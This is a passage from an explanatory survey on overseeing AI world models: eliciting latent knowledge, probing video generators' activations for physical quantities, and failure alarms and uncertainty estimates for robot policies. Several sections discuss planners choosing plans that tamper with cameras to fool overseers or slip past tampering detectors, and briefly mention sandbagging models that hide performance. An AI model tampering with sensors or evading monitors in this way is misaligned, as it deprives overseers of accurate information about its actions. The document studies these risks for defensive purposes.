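The diamond scores also call for caution, because the detectors did about as well when Roger and colleagues replaced the Python keywords and other common words with random letters. They take this as a hint that the models mostly found patterns in the dataset without relying on what they had learned about code. Those patterns might not exist in a real vault.

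These tests also used fixed examples, with no system searching for tampering that the detector would miss. On the diamond dataset, one way of setting the alarm threshold let through 3.8% of fake positives. If a planner considered 100 plans that tamper, and each had an independent 3.8% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be

1 − 0.962¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

A planner that picks the plan with the best rating could then choose one of those.

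### Language models since 2025, and a world model with faulty sensors

Recent work on eliciting latent knowledge mostly concerns language models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells a language model during training how good the oversight of its answers is. In deployment, operators specify ideal oversight and hope the model answers accordingly. This works only if the model extrapolates correctly to a standard of oversight that nobody could provide in training.

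*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) studies models that researchers train to hide something. Because the researchers know what each model is hiding, they can check whether a method for uncovering it works. The paper's survey includes models with implanted secrets, censored models that withhold real information, and *sandbagging* models, which perform worse than they could. In one study, researchers used a weaker model to help recover almost all of the hidden performance of some sandbagging models.

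The closest work on world models concerns faulty sensors. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) uses a world model like DreamerV3's and measures *surprise*, the difference between the latent the model predicts and the latent it infers once the sensor readings arrive. Surprise rose in proportion to the added noise, and it also rose when sensor inputs were missing. But if a world model correctly predicts the footage from a tampered camera, surprise stays low.

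None of these studies trains a reporter on a video model or tests one on footage from a tampered camera. Engineers could build such a test in a conventional simulator, where they can always look up the true position of the cup. They would train a video model on the simulated camera's pictures, attach a reporter, and check the reporter's answers in scenes where the picture is misleading.

### More sensors, and sensors kept in reserve

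An obvious reply is to install more cameras, some of them watching the others. This makes tampering harder, and it makes failed tampering easier to notice. Suppose a planner considers a million plans, and each camera is fooled by one plan in 100, independently of the others. About one plan then fools three cameras at once:

1,000,000 × 0.01³ = 1

With a fourth camera, the expected number falls to 0.01. But this calculation fails if the cameras share a weakness. If one plan in 10,000 corrupts a recorder they all use, 100 of the million plans fool every camera, and adding cameras to the same recorder doesn't lower that number. A scale under the box would be more independent of the robot's camera than a second camera would be, because blocking the view doesn't change the weight.

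Christiano and colleagues support using many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them. A system that can search more complicated plans may find one that fools every sensor, and they consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

The Alignment Forum post *some hacky elk ideas* discusses keeping some sensors out of the predictor's data. This would work best when the reserved sensors record a completely different kind of information, and when tampering with the other sensors doesn't also falsify their readings. For example, a planner rated only on camera footage gains nothing by changing the weight on a hidden scale. The protection weakens if engineers repeatedly reject plans because of the scale's reading, since the surviving plans will increasingly be ones that produce an acceptable reading, whether or not it is accurate.

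### Looking in the box afterwards

For many robot tasks, someone can check the result in person by looking in the box. These inspections provide labels for cases where the footage would have fooled a viewer, and a reporter that imitates viewers gets those cases wrong. A reporter that predicts what an inspector would find could still match the labels, but it would be wrong only where the inspector was also fooled.

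Inspecting every run may be impractical, and a small sample is much more likely to catch frequent tampering than rare tampering. If a robot tampers in 5% of its runs, inspecting 100 random runs gives a 99% chance of finding at least one case, but if it tampers in 0.1% of them, the chance is about 10%.

Some harm also appears too late for overseers to catch. Roger and colleagues expect that overseers will usually have to judge an action within about a week, so they would not check later consequences. And if a single action can cause a disaster, inspecting afterward is too late. The overseer then needs a prediction of the measurements before the action, and a reliable way to tell whether the predicted measurements would be tampered with.

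### Plans that people can follow

Engineers could also allow only actions whose effects people understand. Almost anyone can watch a rendering of a robot arm's movement and notice that the arm will end up in front of the camera, while few people could tell this from a list of poses. Roger and colleagues give a similar reason for trusting the early stage of training, when an AI system imitates human demonstrations and people still understand its actions. Later reinforcement learning may lead it to actions whose effects people can't follow.

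Christiano and colleagues accept that such a limit would avoid the risk, but they worry that plans beyond human understanding could be so effective that somebody will use them anyway. A tabletop arm would lose little under the limit, because most of what it does is easy to follow. A system that runs a power plant or a large security installation might lose much of the advantage people built it for.

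## Reading physical state from a video model's activations

Nobody has yet built a reporter that can tell an overseer when a camera is misleading, but researchers can read simpler facts from inside a video model, such as a ball's speed or whether a closed box contains a ball. They use *probes*, small models trained to read a given quantity from another model's internal activations. A probe that found the cup when the picture didn't show it would give an overseer information they couldn't get by watching.

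### How researchers fit a probe

To test whether a video generator's activations contain a ball's speed, researchers can start with simulated videos, because the simulator records the true speed. They then need the activations the network would have partway through generating each video.

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, get these by running the generator backwards. They compress the known video into its clean latent *z*(0) and move towards noise in small steps:

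*z*(τ + Δ) = *z*(τ) + Δ · *v*(*z*(τ), τ)

As before, τ is the share of noise and *v* is the direction the network predicts. With 100 steps, Δ is 0.01. The path is approximate because undoing a generation step exactly would require the direction at its noisier end, which the researchers don't have yet. The error shrinks in proportion to Δ.

*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) mixes noise directly into the known video's latent and runs the network once. This is faster, but the mixture may not lie on the path the generator would follow.

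Both teams record the activations *h* at one layer and one noise level, and fit a linear probe:

*ŷ* = *w* · *h* + *b*

For a quantity such as speed, Kneifl and colleagues choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimise

Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *w* · *h*ᵢ − *b*)² + λ‖*w*‖²

where *y*ᵢ is the true speed in video *i* and λ penalises large weights. They then test the finished probe on new videos with

*R*² = 1 − Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)² / Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²

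A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always guesses the average *ȳ* scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that gets a negative score. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an event is possible, the score is the share of correct answers.

### Checking that the probe reads the model

A probe can have far more weights than there are training videos, so it can fit almost any labels, including random ones. It may also compute the answer itself from raw information that the model only passes along. Several controls help rule out both problems.

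| Control | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| test on whole videos kept out of training | the probe memorised its examples |
| shuffle the labels between videos and refit | the procedure gives good scores even when there is nothing to find |
| fit the same probe to the model's input | the quantity was already easy to read |
| fit it to an untrained network of the same design | any large network would make the quantity readable |
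| read activations away from the object | the probe relies on the background |
| test in a different scene | the probe relies on one scene's appearance |

Kneifl and colleagues report all of these except the untrained network. With shuffled labels, their average *R*² was −0.056, so the procedure itself doesn't produce good scores. Esmati and colleagues keep videos out of training and probe the input, but don't report results for shuffled labels or an untrained network.

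A network can make facts about a particular video easier to read, but it can't add facts that its input doesn't contain. Kneifl and colleagues write that the networks add information beyond their input, but a score well above the input's shows only that the network has done part of the speed calculation.

### Possible and impossible events

Esmati and colleagues probed three video generators, WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B. They used two video collections, IntPhys and InfLevel, which pair possible events with impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen or passing through another object. They trained the probes on 60% of the data, then used them to classify each remaining clip on its own as possible or impossible, so guessing would be right half the time.

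Averaged over both collections, the probe on WAN-1.3B was right 81.27% of the time, compared with 71.36% for one version of V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA is a demanding comparison because *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reported that it reliably separates possible videos from impossible ones. All three generators averaged higher than both versions of V-JEPA 2 and both versions of VideoMAE, an encoder that learns by filling in hidden pixels. Probes on the compressed latents that the generators receive as input were right 50% of the time.

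These scores are averages over all layers. Accuracy was highest in the middle or later layers of each network. In WAN-1.3B, for example, block 22 of 30 reached 88.9% at its best noise level.

The lead over the encoders disappeared on IntPhys 2, a harder collection with realistic scenes and moving cameras. Every model scored between about 55% and 68%, and the encoders were better at detecting objects whose properties change. Using probes that learn which parts of the video to weight most heavily, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* that LTX did worse than both V-JEPA and VideoMAE on IntPhys 2 and one other benchmark. The ranking of generators and encoders therefore depends on the benchmark and the probe.

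Esmati and colleagues conclude that video generators contain information about physical laws even when their own videos violate those laws. However, the network in these tests receives a finished clip, including the moment when the object vanishes. Distinguishing that clip from a normal one is a different task from generating a normal clip. The probe may also partly detect that a clip is unlike the training videos, in which case it could flag an event that is rare but physically possible.

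The result also depends on how many steps the researchers use to retrace the path to noise. With 20 instead of 100, accuracy for WAN-1.3B fell from 82% to 57%, although the recovered noise still reproduced the video with only mild loss of quality. Esmati and colleagues take this as evidence that the physical information is specific to the exact path. Kneifl and colleagues got high scores without retracing any path, but for other quantities and in larger models.

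Esmati and colleagues also tested whether probes could recover numerical values as well as yes-or-no answers, using videos of a ball flying in an arc from the 2D simulator in Kang and colleagues' study. The probes recovered the starting position almost perfectly from all three generators (*R*² of at least 0.99). For the starting velocity, *R*² was 0.88 for WAN-1.3B and at least 0.99 for the other two. The simulator also provides each ball's mass and size, but the paper gives no results for either.

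### Speed, gravity and mass

Kneifl and colleagues tested more quantities, using 200 rendered videos each of a rolling ball, two colliding balls and a ball thrown through the air. They also probed larger generators, including the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan. The table gives *R*² at τ = 0.5, averaged over ten layers, for probes that read only the tokens around the ball or balls. The last column gives the score for the same kind of probe applied to Wan's input.

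| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 | Wan's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling direction, one axis | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Rolling speed | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Strength of gravity | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Launch angle | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Mass of the rolling ball | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| Total momentum of two balls | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
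| Angle between two balls' paths | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.03 | −0.05 |

The gravity result is the most impressive of these. The strength of gravity varied from video to video and can't be read from any single frame, so the network must combine several frames to make it readable. Speed and direction were already fairly easy to read from the input at this noise level. But at τ = 0.99, where probes on the input did no better than chance, probes on the activations of Wan and CogVideoX still recovered the rolling ball's speed and direction precisely. Open-Sora needed a much less noisy input to do this.

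The score for mass is less impressive than it looks, because the simulator gives every ball the same density and a probe can work out the mass from the size. Probes using only Wan's input got an *R*² of 0.93 for mass when they averaged over the whole picture instead of the area around the ball. A probe trained on these balls would probably give the same mass for a full cup as for an empty one. Kneifl and colleagues didn't probe friction, stiffness or bounciness, which an overseer would want to know before a robot lifts the cup.

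The quantities became readable within the first few layers and stayed readable through the last. According to Kneifl and colleagues' summary, *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) located speed and acceleration about a third of the way through V-JEPA and VideoMAE.

The information is mostly in the tokens around the ball. These are 1% to 2% of the total, but for gravity in Wan they gave an *R*² of 0.92, compared with 0.13 for the average of all tokens. Patches of the same size elsewhere did much worse. The simulator supplied the ball's position, but in real footage engineers would need a tracker to find the right tokens, and a tracker may lose an object that goes out of view.

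Kneifl and colleagues also used probes to read each ball's speed after the collision from tokens for the frames before it. In Wan, the probes scored 80% as high on these tokens as on those for the later frames, compared with 57% in CogVideoX and 51% in Open-Sora. But the network had received the whole video, half mixed with noise, and each token can include information from every frame, so the earlier tokens may have got the outcome from the later ones. To test whether the activations anticipate contact, researchers would have to replace everything after the opening frames with pure noise.

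### Changing the ball's direction

A probe can read a quantity that the network never uses. To find out whether rolling direction affects the generated video, Kneifl and colleagues changed the activations during generation. They first trained a probe with separate weights for every token, because the ball occupies only a few of them. They then rotated each token's activation *h* part of the way towards the probe's weights *d* for that token:

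*h*′ = [ sin((1 − α)θ) · *h* + sin(αθ) · *d* ] / sin θ

Here θ is the angle between *h* and *d*, and α sets the size of the push, about a quarter of the way in all three models. They changed one layer during the first 10 of 40 denoising steps and tested 52 random seeds that would normally make the ball roll left. A program tracked the ball in each video.

| Change | Result | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
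|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards "right" | ball rolls right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Text prompt asking for "right" | ball rolls right | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Push towards "left" | ball rolls right | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Push towards "left" | ball still clearly rolls left | 77% | 50% | 33% |

The push to the right worked better than asking for rightward motion in words, which is good evidence that this direction in the activations influences the motion. The last row shows that the method is also rather destructive. A push to the left should have changed nothing, but afterward two thirds of the Open-Sora videos did not show a ball clearly rolling left. Pushes in random directions would be a useful control for how often disruption alone makes the ball roll right.

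Rolling direction is the only quantity in the study with a successful causal test. For speed, gravity, momentum and the others, the high scores came from activations averaged over many tokens. Pushing every token weakly along one such average direction had no clear effect, and pushing harder ruined the video before the ball changed course. Probes with separate weights for each token failed for these quantities because 200 videos were too few to train them. So it remains unknown whether the generators use a readable value for gravity when they draw a falling ball.

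Esmati and colleagues tried a cruder intervention on their own models. They added noise to one layer's output throughout generation and used their probes to measure how much less plausible the resulting video became. In WAN-1.3B, the most sensitive layers were among the first nine, but plausibility was easiest to read at block 22. A layer where a quantity is easy to read may therefore be a poor place to change it. However, noise in an early layer damages everything computed after it, so this experiment doesn't show that the damaged information was about physics.

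*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) intervenes in VideoMAE, which is an encoder. The experiment can therefore change the model's internal representation of a clip, but it can't show whether a generator would produce different motion.

### A ball in a closed box

Hidden objects are the clearest example of a model containing information that it hardly uses. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested V-JEPA 2's encoder and the predictor that fills in features for hidden regions. They rendered scenes in which a box closes over a ball. For the remaining 3.5 seconds of the clip, a linear probe on the encoder's features for the box classified whether a ball was inside with 91% to 100% accuracy. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames before the box closes, so this result doesn't show that it would retain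 this information in a later clip.

They then opened the box, had the predictor fill in what was inside, and applied the encoder's probe to the result. After the box had been closed for about half a second, the probe detected a ball in 2% of scenes, and after longer delays it detected none. An overseer who probed only the encoder would conclude that the model keeps track of the ball, even though its predictions leave the ball out.

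By contrast, a new probe that Xie and Alanwar trained on the predictor's output could almost perfectly separate scenes in which the box had closed over a ball from the control scenes. So some trace of the earlier events reached the output, but not in the form the encoder uses for a ball at that place. If they had used only the new probe, its high score would have hidden this fault.

They also hid a moving ball without using a box and checked whether the prediction was closer to the features of a scene with the ball or without it. In the middle-sized model, the prediction was closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases at first and in none 0.27 seconds later. The model did better with a stationary ball, averaging 41% after the first half second, but copying the last visible features would have given 97% to 98%. The generator Cosmos also did better when objects were stationary, with predictions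 that favoured a hidden ball in 97% of scenes when the box had stayed still for about a second, but in only 53% when the box had moved.

Xie and Alanwar then trained V-JEPA 2's predictor for 3,000 steps on scenes with boxes, and it predicted the ball every time the box opened. But in a related test, this version often kept predicting a hidden ball even when later frames showed that the ball had gone, so it had learned a strong expectation more than a reliable memory. The training also raised its accuracy on IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%, but similar training without any hidden balls in boxes raised it just as much. A good IntPhys score is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks hidden objects.

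These scenes are simple, and the experiments didn't include V-JEPA 2-AC, the version that plans robot movements. The encoder can also fail in more realistic footage. When Xie and Alanwar added a coin to videos of a real open hand, a probe detected the coin 75% to 89% of the time, but only 56% to 59% after the hand closed.

### The shape of the room

*How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) probes for the layout of a scene. The probe uses features for four frames to estimate the 3D position of every visible point, each point's distance from the camera and the camera's movement. The probe is a small transformer rather than a linear formula, so it can do much more of the calculation itself.

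To measure how much the probe contributes, they also fitted it to two other models. DINOv2 processes each frame separately, so it can't relate one view to another. Other researchers had trained Fast3R specifically to reconstruct 3D scenes, and its training data included the object collection but not the collection of larger scenes. The table gives errors in point positions, so lower is better.

| Features | Single objects | Larger scenes |
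|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.559 | 2.814 |
| V-JEPA | 0.439 | 1.576 |
| Wan 2.1 (14B) | 0.284 | 1.051 |
| Fast3R | 0.262 | 1.379 |

The same probe did much better on Wan's features than on DINOv2's, so Wan must supply a good deal of the 3D information. The labels came from another model, VGGT, rather than from physical measurements, so the probe may also learn VGGT's errors. The test covers only visible surfaces, so it doesn't show whether Wan's features contain anything about hidden objects, such as a child behind a parked car.

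### Features that need no labels

All of these probes find only what researchers thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for recurring patterns without labels. In the version used by *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a network converts each activation *h* into 2,048 features and keeps only the 64 strongest:

*a* = TopK(ReLU(*W*₁(*h* − *b*₁) + *b*₂)), *ĥ* = *W*₂*a* + *b*₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, TopK sets all but the strongest features to zero, and training makes *ĥ* as close to *h* as possible. Because so few features are active at once, each may come to represent one recognisable thing, such as a gripper touching an object. The study applied this method to 500 runs of robot policies to look for patterns linked to success and failure, which could be used to build an alarm.

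*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to general video models rather than models that respond to a robot's actions. *LpWM* (2026) trains an action-conditioned world model whose latents are sparse from the start. In one simulated task, the set of active features indicated which of several laws of motion applied, with 94% to 99% accuracy. In another, with a robot and a cube, the set of active features tracked contact.

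Someone still has to interpret each sparse feature by watching the clips in which it is active and deciding what they have in common. If the feature responds to something the camera doesn't show, such as the weight of a cup, that person may not be able to identify it from the clips.

### Using a probe for oversight

A probe that warns when a world model predicts that a gripper will touch a hand would need to work in kitchens it wasn't trained on. When Kneifl and colleagues applied their probes to new scenes without adjustment, *R*² was negative in 26 of 57 tests. The readings usually stayed in roughly the right order, with a median correlation of about 0.90, but their scale had shifted. For example, if the true speeds are 4, 6 and 8 centimetres a second and the probe's readings are 9, 11 and 13, the correlation is 1 but *R*² is −8.4. A warning set to sound above 10 centimetres a second would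 then sound for two safe movements.

After the researchers corrected the scale with ten labelled videos from each new scene, the median *R*² was 0.88 for Wan, 0.91 for CogVideoX and 0.30 for Open-Sora. The results were worst with a new camera angle. Ten labelled videos are easy to produce in a simulator, but an overseer facing an unfamiliar scene may have none.

Training also affects what probes can read from a model's activations. In *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn*, Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2026) trained two networks of the kind used in robot policies to predict the same future features. One predicted them from the tokens for each part of the image, and the other from a set of extra tokens. They fitted probes on scenes with objects near their usual positions and tested them on scenes with objects farther out. The probes could predict the robot's next action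 from the first network's image tokens, with an *R*² of 0.61, but not reliably from the second's. A probe's failure on the second network may reflect how the network was trained more than how difficult the scene is.

The labels also limit a probe. Outside a simulator, people can label only cases where they know the truth, and a probe trained on those cases could learn to predict what a viewer would believe, like the human simulator in the vault. Inside a simulator, researchers could check the mass probe by making some balls hollow without changing how they look, then rolling each one into a ball of known weight. The collision would reveal each ball's mass even though its size did not. If the probe still gave the same reading for hollow and solid balls of the same size, it would be measuring size.

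## Warning signals that a rollout should not be trusted

A probe that measures mass or speed can detect only one kind of error in a video. Researchers have also built more general warnings that come with a video and show how much an overseer should trust it.

### A learned error score

*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an error detector for a robot policy that practises inside a video world model. The world model generates eight frames at a time. The detector receives these frames, the actions used to generate them, the current frame and the first frame of the rollout. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, where a higher number means the frames are less reliable.

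To train the detector, Chen and colleagues fed recorded actions to the world model and compared the generated frames with the real ones. One measure compares the appearance of objects, another compares distances from the camera, and another compares the paths along which things move. A fourth rates the quality of the generated picture without using the recording. They rescale each measure *s*ₘ with a lower bound *l*ₘ and an upper bound *u*ₘ, and limit the result to the range from 0 to 1:

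*q*ₘ = (*s*ₘ − *l*ₘ) / (*u*ₘ − *l*ₘ)

The detector's target is one minus the average:

*h* = 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃ + *q*₄) / 4

A video that shows a cup rising with the gripper, when the real cup slipped out, might score 0.9 for appearance, 0.9 for distance, 0.2 for motion and 1.0 for picture quality. The target is then only 0.25, because the error barely affects three of the four scores.

Once trained, the detector needs no recording, so it can score videos of actions that no robot has carried out. Chen and colleagues tested it on 50 clips, 18 of which people had marked as faulty. An AUROC of 0.5 in the table would be no better than guessing.

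| Score | Needs the real recording | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | no | 0.94 |
| Appearance of objects | yes | 0.91 |
| Distance from the camera | yes | 0.89 |
| Paths of motion | yes | 0.89 |
| Picture quality | no | 0.31 |

With so few clips, the gaps between the top four could be due to chance. Picture quality did worse than guessing because the faulty clips tended to look better than the ones without faults. Picture quality still makes up a quarter of the detector's target.

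During the policy's training, the score *h* reduces the reward *R* for a clip:

*R*′ = (1 − α*h*)*R*

With α at 0.3, even a clip with the worst possible score keeps 70% of its reward. A reward of zero stays at zero, so the method can't correct the reward when the video wrongly shows a good action failing.

The detector raised the policy's success rate from 69.2% to 77.2% on LIBERO's Spatial tasks and from 49.6% to 52.2% on the Object tasks, but lowered it from 64.0% to 61.6% on the Goal tasks. With α at 1, the Goal rate rose to 66.2%, though choosing α after seeing the results favours the method. On a real humanoid, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for a policy trained with a version of WoVR, a difference too small to show that either policy is better.

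A detector of this kind can catch a cup that melts or jumps. It is much less likely to catch a realistic video of a grip that holds firm when it would slip in reality, because its inputs don't show the friction either. If a child runs into the street once in 100,000 drives, the detector also can't be expected to flag a street scene without one, since nearly all the recordings lack one too.

### Confidence for each part of the picture

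A single score doesn't show which part of a frame is wrong. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trains a network that reads a video model's internal features and estimates its confidence in each number in the latent, meaning the probability that the number lies within a chosen distance of its true value. A colour map shows the uncertain regions in red. In one video, a green object appears from nowhere in the gripper as the robot reaches for a pot, and the map marks that area as uncertain. In another, it marks the part of the scene hidden behind the arm.

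The training loss for a confidence *q* is the *Brier score*, (*q* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the number was close enough and 0 if it wasn't. If the true chance is 0.7, the average loss is

0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*² = (*q* − 0.7)² + 0.21

This is lowest at *q* = 0.7, so the network gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence.

Confidence is *calibrated* if predictions with a confidence of 90% are right 90% of the time. To measure how far a model is from this, researchers sort its predictions into groups with similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

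ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ/*n*) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of predictions in group *m* and *n* is the total. Suppose a model makes 600 predictions with 90% confidence, and 510 of them (85%) are right. It makes another 400 with 50% confidence, and 240 (60%) are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

Mei and colleagues report an error of 0.073 on DROID. The error was 0.100 on 50 runs they recorded of a real arm with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, objects or gripper attachments. The confidences therefore stayed fairly well calibrated outside the training data, although the theory guarantees calibration only for data like those in training.

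A map can be well calibrated without being useful. In the example above, where 750 of the 1,000 predictions were right, a network that gave every prediction a confidence of 75% would have a calibration error of zero, but its map would be a single colour. A better test is the correlation between confidence and actual error, which should be strongly negative. It was −0.15 on DROID and −0.17 on Bridge, another collection of robot recordings. A simpler version that uses one fixed distance reached −0.37 on Bridge. So a red patch is a reason to look more closely, but the absence of red is weak evidence that the video is right.

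The calibration error is also an average over the whole picture, so if a person's hand fills 1% of the frame, the network's confidence about the hand accounts for about 1% of the score. Because the video model has a short history, the network may lose track of an uncertain object after a while.

### When all the samples agree

An older way to estimate uncertainty is to generate several videos from the same inputs and measure how much they differ. In a comparison by Mei and colleagues, this measure had a correlation of 0.42 with the actual error, while their own method's confidence had a correlation of −0.36. The older approach predicted error slightly better, but generating several videos takes far more computation.

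Samples from one model can all share the same mistake. If *x̂* is a predicted quantity and *x* is its true value, the average squared error is

E[(*x̂* − *x*)²] = Var(*x̂*) + (E[*x̂*] − *x*)²

Disagreement between samples reflects only the variance, not the squared bias. If three videos put the cup 29, 30 and 31 centimetres from the edge of the table and the real cup ends up at 10 centimetres, the variance is about 0.7 and the squared bias is 400. Veo 3.1's die landed on the same face every time, so its samples agreed but were wrong about the odds. A model with a strong optimism bias would likewise show the cup in the box in every sample.

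*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) points out that uncertainty penalties depend on the model being uncertain where it is wrong, but generative models can be confident far from their training data. The same caution applies to *World-Coherent Decoding* (2026), which helps a robot choose among several predicted futures before it moves. It ranks them partly by how surprising each video is under the model's own predictions, and partly by how stable the actions were during denoising. If the model predicts success for every grasp, a video of a successful grasp will get a low surprise score even when the real grasp would fail.

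### Checking the prediction against the camera

Once a robot starts to move, its cameras provide evidence from outside the model. *When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses this evidence to decide when a world action model should replan. The model predicts up to 64 actions and the matching future frames. As the robot carries out the actions, a small verifier network receives the latest camera image, the predicted frames as latents, the remaining actions and features of the instruction. The verifier outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, and the robot replans if it falls below 0.5.

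The verifier learned from good action sequences in demonstrations and successful runs, and from bad ones in failed runs. Wang and colleagues created more bad examples by swapping actions, reversing gripper commands, adding noise or shrinking movements. They don't describe running these altered actions to check whether they fail, and Xu and colleagues found that many altered actions still succeed.

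On six tasks with a real two-armed robot, the system's average success rate was 75.00%, compared with 65.83% when replanning after every 16 actions. It also averaged 6.6 calls to the world action model per attempt instead of 25.4, and 41 seconds per attempt instead of 84. Carrying out all 64 actions before replanning required about as few calls, but succeeded only 61.67% of the time.

The success rate on each task is a multiple of 5%, which suggests 20 attempts per task. If so, the verifier had 90 successes in 120 attempts, compared with 79 without it, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in either direction about one time in eight. But the success rate was higher with the verifier on all six tasks.

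Measuring only the similarity between predicted and real images worked less well. In simulation with randomised scenes, the success rate was 88.2% with the full verifier, compared with 85.4% when comparing latents and 85.1% when comparing pixels. A shadow can change many pixels without affecting the plan, and a cup that has turned slightly in the gripper may ruin the next movement even though few pixels change. On five hard tasks, removing the predicted frames lowered success from 76.4% to 71.6%, a bigger drop than removing any other input caused, so the robot's decision to continue does depend on its predicted future.

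The verifier still misses many failures. Wang and colleagues compared its decisions with runs of the same tasks in which the robot always carried out all 64 actions. Those runs failed in 77.8% of the cases where the verifier would have replanned, but also in 31.6% of the cases where it would have continued.

Even a perfect comparison of predicted and actual images can give a warning only after the robot has started moving. That is early enough to stop the robot from continuing after a cup has slipped, but too late if the first sign of trouble is the gripper touching a person's hand.

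### Failures that the robot predicted correctly

Comparing predicted frames with camera frames also does not detect a failure that the robot correctly predicted. *GreenWAM* (Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026) compared a world action model's predicted frames with the actual frames throughout simulated tasks. In one failure, the robot stacked blocks in the wrong order, as its predicted frames had shown. In another, where the scene's background and lighting had been altered, the predicted frames differed from what happened.

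In 19 of 20 randomly chosen failures in ordinary scenes, the prediction matched what happened, including the outcome, such as a block that the gripper never released or an object that fell beside its target. In 13 of 20 randomly chosen failures in altered scenes, the failure came from how the robot perceived the scene, and its predictions either were wrong or correctly showed it picking up the wrong object.

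Prediction error was a useful warning mainly in altered scenes, where success fell from 85% in the runs with the most accurate predictions to 27% in those with the least accurate. In ordinary scenes, success stayed between 86% and 96%, except in the 6% of runs with the largest errors. Failure itself may make later frames harder to predict, but prediction error was already linked to success in the first 100 steps. Altered-scene runs with accurate early predictions succeeded twice as often as those with poor ones.

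For the ordinary failures, an overseer would do better to compare the predicted video with the instruction. Someone who knew the required order of the blocks could have seen the mistake in the prediction before the arm made it. The lead time is short because the robot carries out only 16 steps before it predicts again. Sidorov and colleagues reviewed only failures, so their count doesn't show how often a successful run would have looked wrong to a viewer.

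These results are more encouraging than those for Cosmos3, whose videos often showed success when the actions failed. One likely reason is that GreenWAM starts each short prediction from a new camera image, so the prediction has less time to drift from what the arm is doing.

### Alarms that read a world model's features

An alarm can also work without generating a picture. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give a version of V-JEPA 2-AC the robot's recent frames and next planned actions. The model predicts the features that should follow, and the alarm system averages them across the image to get 1,408 numbers. A small transformer takes the series of these averaged predictions so far and outputs a failure score. The method needs only the policy's images and actions, so it can monitor a policy whose internal workings the overseer cannot access.

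Foresight's training labels record only whether each whole run succeeded, so people don't have to mark when each mistake happened. Unlike Foresight, a probe for speed or mass needs a label for that quantity.

The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold that varies over the run:

δ(*t*) = μ(*t*) + *b*(*t*)

Here μ(*t*) is the average score at time *t* and *b*(*t*) is a margin. Zhang and colleagues set the margin using successful runs kept out of training, so that at most a chosen share α of successful runs should ever cross the threshold. This guarantee applies only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the margin.

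On real robots, the AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.93 for four policies. These scores depended on using the order of events, since a version that judged each moment separately scored between 0.50 and 0.59. On BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of simulated household tasks that average more than 8,500 steps, the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm had a mean of 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier method. These measures count an alarm at any point in the run, so they don't show how early it sounds.

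The alarm can fail when engineers change the policy. It had an AUROC of 0.94 when trained on a policy called π₀.₅ and tested on one called ACT. When it was trained on ACT and tested on π₀.₅, the AUROC was 0.56, close to guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π₀.₅ recovers from mistakes, for example by picking up a toy banana, then going back for the lion it had missed. An alarm trained only on ACT may flag such a recovery as a failure.

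Foresight is also limited by its world model. If the model predicts the same features for a firm grip and a weak one, the alarm can't distinguish them until the camera shows the cup falling. Averaging over the picture also weakens the signal from small details, such as a fingertip at the edge of the frame.

False alarms become a problem when failures are rare. The BEHAVIOR-1K result used an α of 0.20. If a fifth of successful runs do set off the alarm, a score of 0.78 means it catches about 76% of failures. For a robot that fails once in 100 runs, 1,000 runs would then produce about eight correct alarms and 198 false ones.

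The labels also leave a safety gap because they record only whether the robot completed its task. If the arm hits someone's hand while putting the cup in the box, the run still counts as a success, so training makes the alarm less likely to flag runs like it. To catch such runs, engineers would have to label contact with people as a failure and include examples of it in the training data.
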